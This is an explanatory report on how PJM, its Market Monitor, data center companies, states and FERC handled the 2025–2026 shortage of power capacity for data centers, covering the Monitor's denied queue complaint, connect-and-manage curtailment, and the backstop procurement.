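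The coalition and the power producers also argued in their filing that the complaint would add uncertainty to cases already pending at FERC and PJM and hinder data center development, Utility Dive reported. They called answering it "a distraction and a waste of time". FERC was then considering the Energy Department's request for national rules on large loads, and PJM's board was preparing its own plan. The Monitor, by contrast, had argued that a prompt ruling would make the board's task easier.

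A ruling could have helped the board only if it had come within 52 days, but FERC took nearly four months. There is little sign that the complaint delayed the board. FERC also did not wait for national rules before acting on PJM. On November 21, Constellation asked it to speed up a decision on data centers located at power plants. PJM and several utilities objected that this would also get ahead of the national rules, but FERC ruled on December 18.

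The charge of discrimination dates from the August plan. PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2025) collects comments on that plan. In one, an unnamed company with a legal duty to serve its customers argued that PJM may not single out one type of customer and require it to bring generation or be curtailed first. The company objected to obligations "based solely on their size and when they showed up", and the same objection could be made to the Monitor's queue.

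Federal law forbids only undue discrimination, so it matters whether data centers differ from other customers. They are larger than most. The Illinois attorney general's office told PJM that large loads seeking to connect to ComEd over the previous year averaged 700 MW, about twice the demand of Naperville, a city of roughly 150,000 people. The Ohio utility commission's federal energy advocate pointed out that Ohio had approved a tariff for AEP Ohio that covers only data centers, because they pose risks that manufacturers do not. That tariff requires long contracts, minimum payments and collateral, so it is a stronger precedent for higher charges than for delayed connections.

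Utilities owned by American Electric Power asked FERC for permission to sell up to 750 MW of capacity, which they had apparently acquired for data centers that never materialized. The Monitor and the PJM Power Providers Group opposed the request, according to Utility Dive.

The Monitor argued that without special rules, other customers would subsidize data centers. In its October 2025 memo, Monitoring Analytics, the firm that serves as the Monitor, wrote that these customers might have to help pay to keep retiring plants open under every option except having data centers bring new generation. It acknowledged that other customers would share the cost of transmission upgrades under all the options, including its own.

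Treating new data centers differently from existing ones is harder to justify, because two identical buildings would get different treatment if one opened in 2025 and the other applied in 2027. But power plant developers already wait behind earlier applicants, and one of them, Apex Clean Energy, told PJM that letting some plants skip the line would be unduly discriminatory.

The unnamed company also warned that plans like PJM's would "send away investment from our communities", though it didn't estimate how much. This is plausible, because a developer facing a wait into the 2030s has good reason to look at other regions. But a data center that went elsewhere would ease PJM's shortage and lower its capacity prices. The main losers would be the communities that wanted its jobs and tax revenue and the companies that hoped to serve it. Consumer advocates told FERC that PJM should not promote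 data center growth if it conflicts with reliability. The Monitor offered a faster connection to any developer that brought a new power plant.

### What each group stood to gain

Utilities earn a regulated return on their investment in power lines and substations. If a utility spends $1 billion on them for data centers, finances half with shareholders' money, and is allowed to earn 10% on that half, its shareholders would earn about $50 million in the first year. A queue that delayed data centers could also delay some of this investment. PJM's August plan would not have delayed it, and one anonymous commenter complained that the plan would hurt investors in power plants and data centers while apparently leaving utilities unaffected.

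Owners of existing plants gain from high capacity prices. A 1,000 MW nuclear plant credited with 96% of its capacity would receive about $10 million a year at the 2024/2025 price and about $114 million at the 2028/2029 price. The Natural Resources Defense Council expected virtually all of the extra money to be a windfall for existing plants, according to a summary of its analysis in PA Environment Daily (2025). Constellation and the two trade groups for power producers had defended the high prices of the 2025/2026 auction against challenges at FERC. Constellation argued that the prices were already leading owners to keep plants open, Utility Dive reported.

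These owners can also sell power directly to data centers, which sometimes brings them into conflict with utilities. Utility Dive reported that Constellation accused Exelon's utilities of refusing to cooperate on studies needed to serve data centers at four Constellation nuclear stations. Exelon had a commercial reason to resist, because a data center supplied directly by a power plant may pay a utility less to use its wires.

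Data center developers want an early connection because a finished building without power earns nothing. A rule that ties that connection to a new gas plant could add years to a project.

The companies' interests help explain why the main industry proposals in PJM's 2025 talks would have let data centers connect without waiting for new plants. Those interests don't make the companies' objections wrong, because the Monitor had to prove its case no matter who pointed out the gaps in it.

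### What the companies proposed instead

The Data Center Coalition and the governors of Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia presented a joint proposal on October 24, 2025, according to a letter from the PJM Legislators Collaborative (2025), a group of state lawmakers. The utilities Exelon and PPL later joined them. Under the November version from the coalition, governors and Exelon, a data center that volunteered to bring its own generation could get a faster connection.

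A data center that volunteered would sign a power purchase agreement with a power plant or make a similar financial commitment. The plant's accredited capacity would have to match the data center's demand plus the reserve margin. PJM would study the plant within 90 days if it was near the data center, or within 180 days if it was elsewhere in the same delivery area, although the sponsors were still discussing these deadlines. If the plant was late, the data center could connect only if it agreed to cut its grid use by an equivalent amount in an emergency, just before PJM resorted to blackouts.

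For volunteers, this comes fairly close to the Monitor's rule. The main difference is that other data centers could keep connecting as before. East Kentucky Power Cooperative, a utility that wanted stricter rules, objected that the package had "no mechanism to defer" those data centers. The Sierra Club and other groups predicted that data centers would bring generation only when that was cheaper than relying on existing customers. Staff from 12 of the region's 14 utility commissions warned PJM not to depend only on voluntary programs.

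The number of developers who volunteer would depend on how long an ordinary grid connection takes. Enchanted Rock, which favors pairing large loads with on-site generation, told PJM that large loads faced "extremely long interconnection timelines". If that is right, a faster connection would be worth paying for. A developer who could already connect in 18 months would have much less reason to finance a power plant.

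The proposal also accepted more kinds of generation than the Monitor would. A data center could pay to expand a plant, keep one from retiring, or support one that had failed to sell its capacity in the last auction. Keeping a plant from closing helps the region, but supporting plants with unsold capacity would add little now because PJM bought nearly everything on offer in July 2026.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined the power producers Calpine, Constellation and Talen in a separate *Joint Stakeholder Package* (2025). They wanted PJM's forecast to count only data centers with a verifiable commitment, such as a service agreement or collateral, and wanted PJM to check the forecast against limits such as chip supply. The coalition and the governors borrowed these ideas.

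The package would also have paid data centers to use less grid power in emergencies, within fixed limits. One option capped interruptions at 24 hours a year and six hours at a time, the other at 100 hours a year and ten hours at a time. The power producer Vistra cited PJM modeling to argue that such flexibility could prevent most outages. In that modeling, a shortage of about 5,000 MW would leave the region unable to meet demand for eight hours at the 95th percentile and 58 hours in the worst case. The 24-hour option would cover the eight hours but not the 58, and PJM's latest shortage is larger than 5,000 MW.

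Data centers could also run their backup generators in an emergency. Protect Fauquier (2025), a Virginia residents' group, estimated that the state had approved 22 GW of them, mostly highly polluting diesel units and often close to homes. Running them would relieve the grid by less than 22 GW, because a backup generator normally replaces only the power its own data center would have used.

If these measures were not enough, the package called for a backstop whenever an auction secured less than 98% of the required capacity, starting with 2028/2029. New plants, reopened plants and some expensive existing ones could then receive the maximum auction price for up to seven years. The July 2026 auction secured about 96%, which would have triggered the backstop. Vistra opposed this, warning that the region might overbuild and weaken the price signals that guide investment. Vistra owns plants, so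 it would also have lost revenue if the extra supply lowered prices.

The power companies East Kentucky, Dominion and Vistra each proposed penalties for electricity suppliers that failed to secure enough capacity for their customers. The penalties would have pushed suppliers to sign contracts with power plants, as the Monitor wanted, but without keeping data centers off the grid. East Kentucky argued that existing plants should count toward this requirement, because a utility that had planned ahead should not have to pay for capacity twice.

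The developer Competitive Power Ventures doubted that data centers would bring enough generation on their own. It asked PJM to guarantee new plants the auction price for ten years.

### What they have done since

PJM's board took up some of these ideas in January 2026. The *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) credits individual elements to the organizations that presented them. The news site Energy Connects reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Constellation and Talen all contributed. The board's plan included better forecasting and a backstop, but also something many companies had opposed, mandatory curtailment for data centers without their own capacity.

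The industry also criticized PJM's proposed rules for data centers located at power plants. The Data Center Coalition told FERC that the rules would "not enable commercially viable arrangements", and Vistra predicted long delays, according to Utility Dive. The Monitor objected to the proposal as well.

By mid-2026, data center companies publicly accepted that growth on this scale requires new supply. In June, the Data Center Coalition agreed in its *DCC Connect & Manage Alternative* (2026) that "new capacity should accompany significant new load additions", but it wanted states to lead implementation. Utilities and data center companies also backed a White House "Ratepayer Protection Pledge". Maryland's Office of People's Counsel later argued that PJM's backstop plan conflicted with the pledge because other customers could end up paying for power plants that data centers need.

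Power producers said they were waiting for data centers to sign contracts. Glen Thomas, president of the PJM Power Providers Group, made this argument in a June 2026 piece, *In PJM, power developers are ready to build but need data center contracts, transmission*. He wrote that more than 55 GW of projects had cleared PJM's queue and that over 800 more, totaling 220 GW, had just applied.

A long contract matters because lenders have more confidence in it than in future market prices. E-Cubed Policy Associates, representing a plant owner and a cooperative, put the cost of a new combined-cycle gas plant at $2,000 to $2,400 per kilowatt, or $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion for a 600 MW plant. By a rough calculation, that plant would earn about $56 million from one year's capacity auction at the July 2026 price and a 78% credit. Seven years at that price would bring in only about $390 million, though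 the plant would also earn money from selling energy.

The Monitor's rule would have given data centers a strong reason to sign such contracts, but Thomas's group had asked FERC to dismiss the complaint. The rule would have helped developers of new plants while limiting what owners of existing plants could earn from data centers, and a power producer can both develop new plants and own existing ones.

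Buyers have continued to pursue existing plants. Hull Street Energy sought to buy the Lee County plant in Illinois and the Tait plant in Ohio, a sale the Monitor opposed. The two plants have a combined rating of 1,267 MW, according to Developments Today's *A power plant sale is turning into a broader fight*.

Homer City Generation, which is developing a project in Pennsylvania that pairs a data center with a new power plant, told PJM in November 2025 that utilities won't include a new plant in a data center's study until the plant has a signed connection agreement. The study may then call for expensive upgrades that the plant would make unnecessary. Signing a power purchase agreement before both sides know the real cost of connecting is risky, because the penalties for ending it can be high. Homer City asked PJM to study the plant and the data center together. A year later, PJM proposed doing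 so in its Fast Energization plan.

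## Connecting data centers now and cutting their power in a shortage

The main alternative to a waiting line is to connect data centers as soon as the wires are ready and cut their grid power first when supply runs short. PJM calls this "connect and manage". A developer would not have to wait for a new power plant but would have to accept some interruptions that would otherwise fall on other customers. PJM asked FERC to approve a version of this plan in August 2026, and FERC rejected most of it in October. New data centers can therefore still connect without their own capacity, and PJM has no approved rule for cutting their power before anyone else's.

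### From a mandatory plan to a failed vote

PJM's first version of this plan, from August 2025, was mandatory. It put large new customers without their own supply in a category called "non-capacity-backed load." PJM would not have bought capacity for them and would have cut their power first in a shortage. After data center companies and others criticized the plan, PJM dropped the mandatory part and turned to voluntary measures. This eased the legal objections, but a data center could then choose not to volunteer and keep the same right to power in a shortage as a household.

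On November 19, 2025, PJM's members voted on twelve competing packages, and none won enough support, which left the choice to PJM's board. David Mills, PJM's chair and interim chief executive, said "This is not a yes/no to data centers" in PJM's announcement of the board's decision two months later (PJM, 2026).

### The board's decision of January 16, 2026

PJM's board declined to create a queue for large loads or restrict their connection in any other way. It instead combined better load forecasts, a faster track for new generation, connect and manage, and a backstop procurement, according to its decision letter (PJM, 2026).

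The forecasting changes would give states a larger role in reviewing data center projects and help PJM find duplicate requests. The faster track was for data centers, electricity suppliers or states that brought new power generation. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) approved this track on June 9.

Data centers would not have to bring generation, but those that connected without it would have their power curtailed before PJM called on customers who are paid to reduce their use in an emergency. The letter, attached to PJM's *Informational Report* (2026), credits this approach to the PJM Legislators Collaborative, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Joint Consumer Advocates. The consumer advocates had told FERC a month earlier that PJM must refuse data centers it could not serve. They may have seen curtailment as the next best protection for existing customers.

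The board expected curtailments to be rare and short. It did not set a maximum number of hours.

### The White House and governors' principles

The White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of PJM's states released a statement of principles on the same day. Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two documents, dates the signing to January 15.

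The principles called for a backstop auction by September 2026 that would guarantee new plants a price for 15 years. PJM's regular auctions guarantee a price for only one year. The board agreed that one year was short for an investment as long-lived as a power plant, but it did not choose a contract length in January.

The principles were also more specific than the board's instructions about who should pay. PJM would first charge electricity suppliers whose new data centers had neither secured new capacity nor agreed to curtailment. Any remaining cost would go to suppliers still short of capacity. The governors agreed to use their authority to make sure state utility commissions protected households and passed the costs on to those data centers. The board only told its staff to consider charging suppliers whose growing demand had left them short of capacity.

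The principles did not directly address connect and manage, although they gave data centers a financial reason to accept curtailment. They also stated that PJM did not need to consult its members further. The board consulted members anyway, and the talks on the backstop and on connect and manage lasted until July.

### Which data centers PJM would curtail

PJM (2026) filed the plan on August 13 under a new name, "interim resource adequacy service". The board said in July that the new name was more accurate because the plan did not govern the physical connection of data centers. FERC was addressing physical connection in a separate case.

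PJM would register every new or existing customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. According to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, affiliated buildings within a mile could count as one site, which would make it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a campus. Utilities would report each customer's location, opening date, expected growth and backup generators.

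The new curtailments would apply only to large loads that entered service after June 1, 2027. That would have given developers a reason to open by that date.

A data center could avoid curtailment by bringing new capacity or receiving a share of what PJM bought through the backstop. A 400 MW data center with enough new capacity for 300 MW would have only the remaining 100 MW subject to curtailment. The owner of the new capacity would generally have to offer it in PJM's auctions for ten years in a row and accept whatever price the auction set.

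The plan may have required less new generation than the Monitor wanted. In July, PJM's board wrote that new supply must fully cover a data center, measured by installed capacity, before PJM would include its demand in future auctions. Installed capacity normally means rated output. Read literally, this would let a 500 MW combined-cycle gas plant cover a 500 MW data center, leaving the region about 87 MW short of accredited capacity. The Monitor's rule would require a plant of about 615 MW.

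The board also changed its mind about the regular auctions. In January it wanted to keep data centers without their own capacity in the auctions, because removing them probably wouldn't bring the price below its maximum and would let them avoid capacity costs. In July, without revisiting that objection, it decided to exclude their demand from 2029/2030 onward, arguing that existing customers should not pay higher prices because of these data centers.

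The exclusion would have covered only growth beyond the 2028/2029 forecast, which already included about 16,400 MW of data center growth. The PJM Legislators' Collaborative (2026) wanted PJM to remove all large loads immediately until they brought new capacity. In its reply, PJM (2026) cited the narrower exclusion as evidence that it had listened.

### Who would give the order, and when

PJM would tell each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility and its state would decide which data centers to curtail. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM would divide the total among areas according to each area's share of new large loads without new generation.

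PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) places the new step at the first of three emergency alert levels. Together with Power Magazine's account, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. PJM uses the available power plants and customers who voluntarily reduce their use in response to prices. It then cuts certain exports and other non-firm transactions.
2. At alert level 1, PJM orders utilities to curtail new large loads that lack their own capacity.
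3. Still at level 1, PJM calls on the first group of customers who have committed to reduce their use in return for payment.
4. At level 2, PJM calls on further paid reductions and emergency output from power plants.
5. At level 3, PJM can use backup generators, lower the voltage and, as the last resort, order utilities to disconnect customers.

Under the current rules, PJM would go from the first step to the third. The new second step would make data centers without capacity the first customers to face mandatory cuts, but PJM would not have to cut their power every time the region was short of capacity on paper. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, said actual cuts would depend on conditions that day.

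PJM also proposed to pay data centers for the power they gave up, at up to half the rate it uses to penalize suppliers that fail to perform in an emergency. Data centers could waive the payment, and states would decide which retail customers paid for it.

A data center that ignored the order would lose this payment, because PJM would pay only for verified reductions. Neither the board's letter nor PJM's summary of the proposal mentions any other penalty for the data center. The utility might be able to disconnect the data center, depending on state rules and the contract between them.

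### One hot afternoon with a 3,000 MW deficit

Suppose the plan had taken effect, and it is 5 p.m. on a very hot day in July 2028. PJM has used every ordinary source of power and is still 3,000 MW short of what it needs for demand and operating reserves. Three utilities together serve 6,000 MW of new data centers that lack their own capacity: 3,000 MW in Virginia, 2,000 MW in Ohio and 1,000 MW in Illinois.

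PJM has already warned the utilities to prepare. It now orders cuts of 1,500 MW in Virginia, 1,000 MW in Ohio and 500 MW in Illinois. The Ohio utility serves five such data centers, each using 400 MW. It could ask each to cut 200 MW, or disconnect two and halve the power to another. The data centers could switch to backup generators or slow their computing.

If the data centers make the full cut, households are unaffected and PJM doesn't have to call on the customers it pays to reduce their use. But if the data centers deliver only 80% of the reduction, PJM is still 600 MW short and must move to the next step. Other customers lose power involuntarily only if the later measures also fail to cover the shortage.

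Under the Monitor's proposal, the 6,000 MW of data centers would still be waiting to connect, and PJM would have about 3,000 MW to spare. Existing customers would be safer because their supply would not depend on anyone following an order to cut the data centers' power at 5 p.m.

To provide that extra safety, the data centers would have to wait in the queue without grid power. If they were connected and running constantly, they would use about 52.6 million megawatt-hours a year. Giving up 3,000 MW for 58 hours would reduce that by 174,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.3%. This difference is the best argument for connect and manage, provided that the cuts are reliable and total only a few hours.

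### Whether PJM could enforce the cuts

The Monitor had objected in 2025 that PJM could neither order nor enforce such cuts and would be "allocating blackouts rather than ensuring reliability".

PJM accepts part of this objection. In its January letter, the board acknowledged that PJM cannot order individual retail customers to reduce their demand. The board said PJM doesn't need to, because it can set the size of the cut and let utilities choose which customers to cut. PJM already relies on utilities this way when it has to order blackouts.

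PJM can therefore reduce demand in an emergency, but that does not guarantee that the data centers will be the ones to lose power. Every utility would also need a workable procedure for curtailing them and the right to use it. A utility that failed to curtail its data centers might have to cut power to other customers if the shortage got worse.

Events in 2026 also gave the Monitor some support. On September 1, PJM asked the US Department of Energy (DOE) for emergency authority to use backup generators at large loads as a last resort before interrupting ordinary customers. DOE granted the request the same day, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM would have needed the order less if it already had a dependable way to call on these generators, although limits on running diesel engines may also have been a reason for the request.

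PJM's experience with paid reductions is another reason for caution. PJM told FERC in January that customers who had agreed in advance to cut their power use performed disappointingly when it called on them in the summer of 2025. A few large data centers should be easier to monitor than thousands of smaller customers, but a single refusal would leave a larger shortfall.

The Monitor's charge of "blackouts" better fits data centers that never agreed to interruptions and have no other source of power. PJM's plan would have covered these, but also data centers that chose early service and have their own generators. Those would keep running when their grid power was cut, and their neighbors would keep their power.

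### How often data centers would have to cut back

Estimates of the hours affected vary widely. The PJM modeling that Vistra cited in 2025 showed eight hours a year in a bad case and 58 in the worst, or 0.1% and 0.7% of the year. That modeling assumed a smaller shortage than PJM had in either of its last two auctions.

The hours of shortage would also increase faster than data center demand. Suppose a grid has just enough power plants for its existing peak, and demand comes within 2,000 MW of that peak for 15 hours a year and within 10,000 MW for 250 hours. If 2,000 MW of data centers connect and run constantly, the grid is short for 15 hours a year. If 10,000 MW connect, five times as much, it is short for 250 hours, almost 17 times as long.

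This makes the Monitor's warning of frequent interruptions plausible. Connect and manage could work well for the first few thousand megawatts but badly for the last. PJM planned to use it only until new supply caught up, but a data center would have had no guarantee of when that would happen.

Data centers use power at a nearly constant rate. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026), Pilong told FERC in October that this makes reliability harder to maintain in spring and fall, when owners normally take plants and power lines out of service for maintenance. PJM may therefore need data centers to cut back in those seasons as well as on summer afternoons.

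Data centers use power constantly, but many have backup generators and could draw less from the grid in an emergency. The annual limits on interruptions in the 2025 package from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three power producers suggest that the companies could accept a known number of them. The limits are weaker evidence that the companies would accept an open-ended obligation, and the proposal does not show how a data center will perform during a heat wave.

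DOE (2026) reported that conditions in PJM during a heat wave on the evening of July 2, 2026, "nearly compelled" the department to order backup generators to run. PJM could therefore need flexible data centers even in a year when it has met its capacity target.

### Buying the missing capacity

Connect and manage would determine who loses power in a shortage, but it would not by itself lead to new power plants. The backstop procurement was meant to get them built.

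PJM's tariff already allowed a backstop purchase if three auctions in a row fell short. After the December 2025 auction fell short, the board decided not to wait for two more shortfalls. It began formal talks with members in April 2026 and added connect and manage to the talks in May, as PJM (2026) told FERC. It also moved the backstop purchase forward from 2027 to September 2026, according to *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September* (Acharya, 2026).

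Howland (2026) reported the members' progress in early July in *PJM stakeholders advance data center backstop procurement plan*. This time the members agreed, giving a coalition's proposal more than two-thirds of the weighted vote. But the proposal made buying voluntary, and the board concluded that this might not bring in enough capacity, so it chose a mandatory purchase instead and filed the plan with FERC on July 31.

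PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) describes two parallel routes. PJM would help data centers and other buyers find power developers willing to sign private contracts. It would then buy enough to cover whatever remained of the 6,831 MW shortfall in the July auction. New plants, batteries and customers offering new demand reductions could compete if they were ready by June 1, 2032.

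Each winning project would receive the price it had offered. If a plant offered its capacity at $500 per megawatt-day and the regular auction price was $325, electricity suppliers would pay the plant the $175 difference. If the auction price later rose to $600, the plant would return $100. This would protect the plant's owner from low prices and partly protect customers from high ones.

The average price of the winning offers could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day. If PJM bought all 6,831 MW at that average, the capacity would cost about $1.4 billion a year. At a regular auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, about $570 million of this would be on top of what the plants earned in the auction.

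A 600 MW combined-cycle gas plant with a 78% capacity credit would receive about $95 million a year at $555 per MW-day, or $1.4 billion over 15 years. That is about the top of the estimated range for the cost of building one.

All the contracts would end in May 2043, so a plant that opened on the last permitted date in 2032 would have 11 years of guaranteed revenue instead of 15. PJM planned to choose the projects with the earliest opening dates first and then the cheapest among them. Even so, some of the capacity bought to fix a shortage in 2028 might not arrive until 2032. Before then, PJM would have to cut power to data centers whenever supply ran short.

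PJM would charge a late plant 20% of its contract price for the capacity it failed to deliver, or about $19 million a year for the gas plant above. After three years of delay, PJM would cancel the contract. The penalty would not apply if a late grid upgrade was the only cause of the delay.

### Who would pay for the backstop

PJM proposed to divide the cost among utility areas according to how much each area's large-load demand was expected to grow from 2026 to 2028. It would fix those shares for all 15 years. An area that had overestimated its growth could therefore have kept paying for data centers that never opened.

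Within each area, PJM would bill electricity suppliers, and states would determine how much of the bill data centers paid. If the local utility did not assign the cost, PJM would spread it over all the area's customers, including households. PJM conceded that without state rules it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers.

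This falls short of what the White House and governors wanted, but PJM could not achieve that alone because it has no authority over the rates that individual data centers pay. The governors had promised in January to use their own authority over those rates.

### What FERC has allowed so far

FERC accepted the backstop on September 29, 2026, but suspended it for five months. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC ordered further review of how PJM would divide the cost, what a utility would owe if it left PJM, and how much collateral electricity suppliers would have to post. It encouraged PJM to file a revised plan instead of waiting for that review to finish.

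PJM did so on October 29. Under the new plan, each area's share would depend on the growth in large loads between its actual peak in summer 2026 and the 2028/2029 forecast. Utilities would have to report only firm growth, which should reduce the risk of charging customers for speculative projects. PJM also lowered the collateral requirement and removed an option for some municipal utilities and cooperatives to stay out.

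The purchase would now begin on March 1, 2027, with results on May 10, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). PJM will recalculate the shortfall before the purchase begins. If the target fell to 630 MW, the lowest figure Jefferies analysts suggested in November, the capacity would cost at most about $130 million a year. FERC's usual 60-day period to act on the revised plan ends on December 28, 2026.

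On October 9, FERC ruled on the connect and manage proposal. It accepted the registry and the definition of a large load but rejected the curtailment service and the rules for bringing new capacity. Howland reported that FERC found the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. These findings support the Monitor's doubts about PJM's authority to curtail.

PJM can now keep a list of large data centers, but it still has no general rule for cutting their power first. In a shortage in the winter of 2026–27, it would turn first to the customers it already pays to reduce their electricity use. It might again need an emergency order from the Department of Energy to call on data centers' backup generators before a blackout.

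## How federal regulators ruled and what they did next

FERC denied the complaint because the Monitor had not proved its case. The ruling did not settle whether data centers should have to wait for new power plants. Less than three months later, FERC opened its own case against PJM's rules for large loads. That case could change how PJM studies transmission for data centers and who pays for it, but FERC addressed the shortage of power plants only by asking PJM for a report.

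### What a complaint has to prove

A complaint under section 206 of the Federal Power Act can succeed if the complainant shows that a company has violated its tariff, a FERC order or the law. It can also succeed if the complainant shows that an existing rule is unjust, unreasonable, unduly discriminatory or preferential, even if the company follows it. In that case, FERC sets a replacement rule. The complainant has the burden of proof.

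If a tariff gives PJM 90 days to study a project and PJM takes 150, a developer can prove the violation by showing when the study began and ended. If PJM finishes in 90 days and the developer thinks that is too slow, the developer has to prove that the deadline itself is unreasonable, which takes evidence about harm and alternatives. The Monitor's task was closer to the second case, but harder, because the Monitor objected to the absence of a rule.

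FERC's procedural Rule 206 requires a complaint to clearly identify the action or inaction that the complainant considers unlawful and to explain how it violates the legal standard.

### PJM's answer

In its answer of December 15, 2025, PJM argued that the Monitor had identified no violation of a statute, regulation, tariff or other governing document. It cited a 2015 case in which FERC dismissed a complaint against the utility Puget Sound Energy because the complaint did not name a specific provision the utility had violated.

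The Monitor had cited PJM's agreements and Order No. 2000, but mainly as sources of PJM's power to refuse data centers. The comparison with the Puget Sound case is therefore fair on the question of violations. It is less apt for the Monitor's fallback claim that PJM's rules were unreasonable without such a power, because the Monitor could not cite a provision that the tariff lacked.

PJM also called the complaint premature because its board was still considering twelve proposals and had adopted none. The Monitor could comment later if PJM proposed new rules under section 205. By the time FERC ruled, the board had chosen to connect data centers and curtail them in a shortage, but PJM had not yet filed that plan.

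Waiting for PJM to file would have put the Monitor at a disadvantage. In a section 205 case, FERC decides whether the filing company's proposal is just and reasonable, and the company does not have to show that it is better than the alternatives. The Monitor could have argued against PJM's plan but could not have made FERC choose the queue instead.

PJM next argued that the Monitor really wanted a declaratory order but had not met the filing requirements for one, which include a fee. A petition for such an order might have suited the Monitor's main question, whether PJM already had the power to make data centers wait. But FERC can decline to answer such a petition, and an answer would not by itself have changed PJM's tariff.

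Finally, PJM objected that FERC was already considering national rules for large loads. It cited *City of Anaheim v. FERC*, a 1984 appeals court decision, for the principle that an agency should not use an individual case to replace a pending rulemaking. The Monitor had made the same argument for a queue in that rulemaking, so FERC would have the Monitor's views whatever it decided in this case.

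Later events have weakened this argument. FERC ruled on data centers beside power plants three days later, and in June 2026 it opened separate cases against six regional grid operators in response to the rulemaking proposal.

### The order of March 23, 2026

FERC's order (194 FERC ¶ 61,227) rejected the claims that PJM was violating its obligations and that its tariff was unlawful. According to RTO Insider, FERC found that the Monitor had not shown that lacking the power to refuse large loads would cause PJM to violate any legal requirement or make its governing documents unjust and unreasonable.

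FERC read the national reliability standards as requiring PJM to identify a shortfall but not to eliminate it. PJM can therefore comply with the standards even when it reports a shortfall as large as the 6,517 MW for 2027/2028. This reading answers the Monitor's argument that PJM was obliged to act, but it does not make a shortfall that large safe.

In paragraph 39 of the order, which NYSRC quotes, FERC also wrote that the complaint did not meet "certain basic requirements" of its procedural rules. It said the rejection was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues the deficient complaint raises". FERC called those issues "very important" and named reliable transmission service and resource adequacy among them.

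This language resembles PJM's argument that the Monitor had failed to identify a violation. RTO Insider and NYSRC both say the complaint was denied because the Monitor did not meet its burden of proof, and neither cites the pending national rulemaking as a reason. The criticism of the filing makes the denial weaker evidence about the queue's merits, since a strong proposal can lose because of a weak complaint.

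FERC wrote that it was "considering and adjudicating" the same issues in other cases. It also expected further filings from PJM on data centers beside power plants, the backstop procurement, and connect and manage. FERC has since suspended the backstop and, as Howland reported, rejected the curtailment plan, so neither measure protects existing customers yet.

### What the order did not decide

The order did not decide whether PJM could adopt a load queue through its own filing. PJM had not proposed one, so FERC had no rules to evaluate. The Monitor failed to prove that PJM needs a queue, but that has little bearing on whether PJM may adopt one.

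FERC's October decision on the curtailment plan is a more direct warning than the March order for a filing that proposes a queue, because a queue would raise the same questions about discrimination and state authority.

To appeal a FERC order in court, a party must first request a rehearing within 30 days of the order. For the March order, the deadline was April 22. PJM's record of legal activity through April 9 lists no rehearing request from the Monitor, but it is unclear whether the Monitor made one in the remaining 13 days. If it did not, it lost the chance to appeal this order, though it could still bring a new complaint with better evidence.

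### Public Citizen and the reliability alert

Public Citizen criticized the denial and compared it with an alert on large loads that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued in May 2026. The comparison suggests that FERC rejected a pause on new data centers just before NERC, which is responsible for reliability standards, warned about them.

NERC's alert supports the general claim that large loads can threaten reliability, but it concerns a partly different risk. The Monitor worried that PJM would have too few power plants to meet peak demand. NERC also worried about how large computing loads behave once connected, which can cause problems even when there are enough plants.

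For example, suppose a lightning strike briefly lowers the voltage on a transmission line, and data centers using 1,500 MW all switch to their batteries to protect their equipment. The grid suddenly has 1,500 MW more generation than demand, and operators have to reduce output quickly to keep voltage and frequency within safe limits. A queue based on capacity would not prevent this, because the data centers could all disconnect at once even if each had brought its own power plant.

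The remedies for that risk are mostly technical, such as better models of data centers and equipment that can ride through a brief disturbance. The alert and the Monitor's proposal overlap on careful study before connection, which would help with both risks. The alert came after the March order, so FERC could not have considered it when it ruled on the complaint.

### The Energy Secretary's proposal

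The national rulemaking began on October 23, 2025, a month before the complaint, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a law that lets his department propose rules for FERC to consider. His proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency collects comments before it drafts a rule.

Wright wanted standard procedures and agreements for connecting large loads to the transmission system. He also proposed studying large loads together with power plants. If a data center is near a plant, much of the plant's power travels only a short distance, so the two together may need fewer upgrades than either would alone.

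The Energy Department's proposal and the Monitor's complaint both called for a more orderly process, but the department wanted to connect data centers faster, while the Monitor wanted PJM to slow connections whenever supply was short. Standard procedures could serve either aim, depending on whether they included a test for capacity.

Wright had set FERC a deadline of April 30, 2026. At its April 16 meeting, FERC announced that it would miss the deadline (Camacho, 2026, *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*). It promised instead to act by the end of June in a way that would be "quick, efficient, and legally durable" (quoted in the Troutman Energy Report). At the same meeting, commissioners criticized how PJM had handled the White House's request for a special auction to secure power for data centers.

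### Data centers beside power plants

FERC had meanwhile dealt with the narrower problem of co-location in PJM, in which a data center connects directly to a power plant's equipment instead of to a utility's lines. On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because the tariff did not address the terms of service for these arrangements with "sufficient clarity or consistency", according to FERC's *Order on Compliance and Directing Further Compliance* (2026).

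The ruling shows that a gap in a tariff can be unlawful, as the Monitor had argued in its fallback claim. But FERC had a fuller record in the co-location case, which it had opened itself in February 2025 and combined with an earlier complaint from Constellation. FERC also found that the missing provisions had led to a specific harm, the unequal treatment of co-located arrangements, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in its Tariff*. The Monitor's objection was nearly the opposite, because it wanted PJM to stop treating new data centers like other customers.

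FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* (2025) required PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. With firm contract demand, a customer reserves a fixed amount of grid power and agrees never to draw more. A 500 MW data center beside a 400 MW plant might reserve 100 MW. If the plant broke down, the data center would have to reduce its use by 400 MW or find another source on site. Non-firm contract demand can be interrupted, and an interim service applies until the necessary transmission upgrades are complete.

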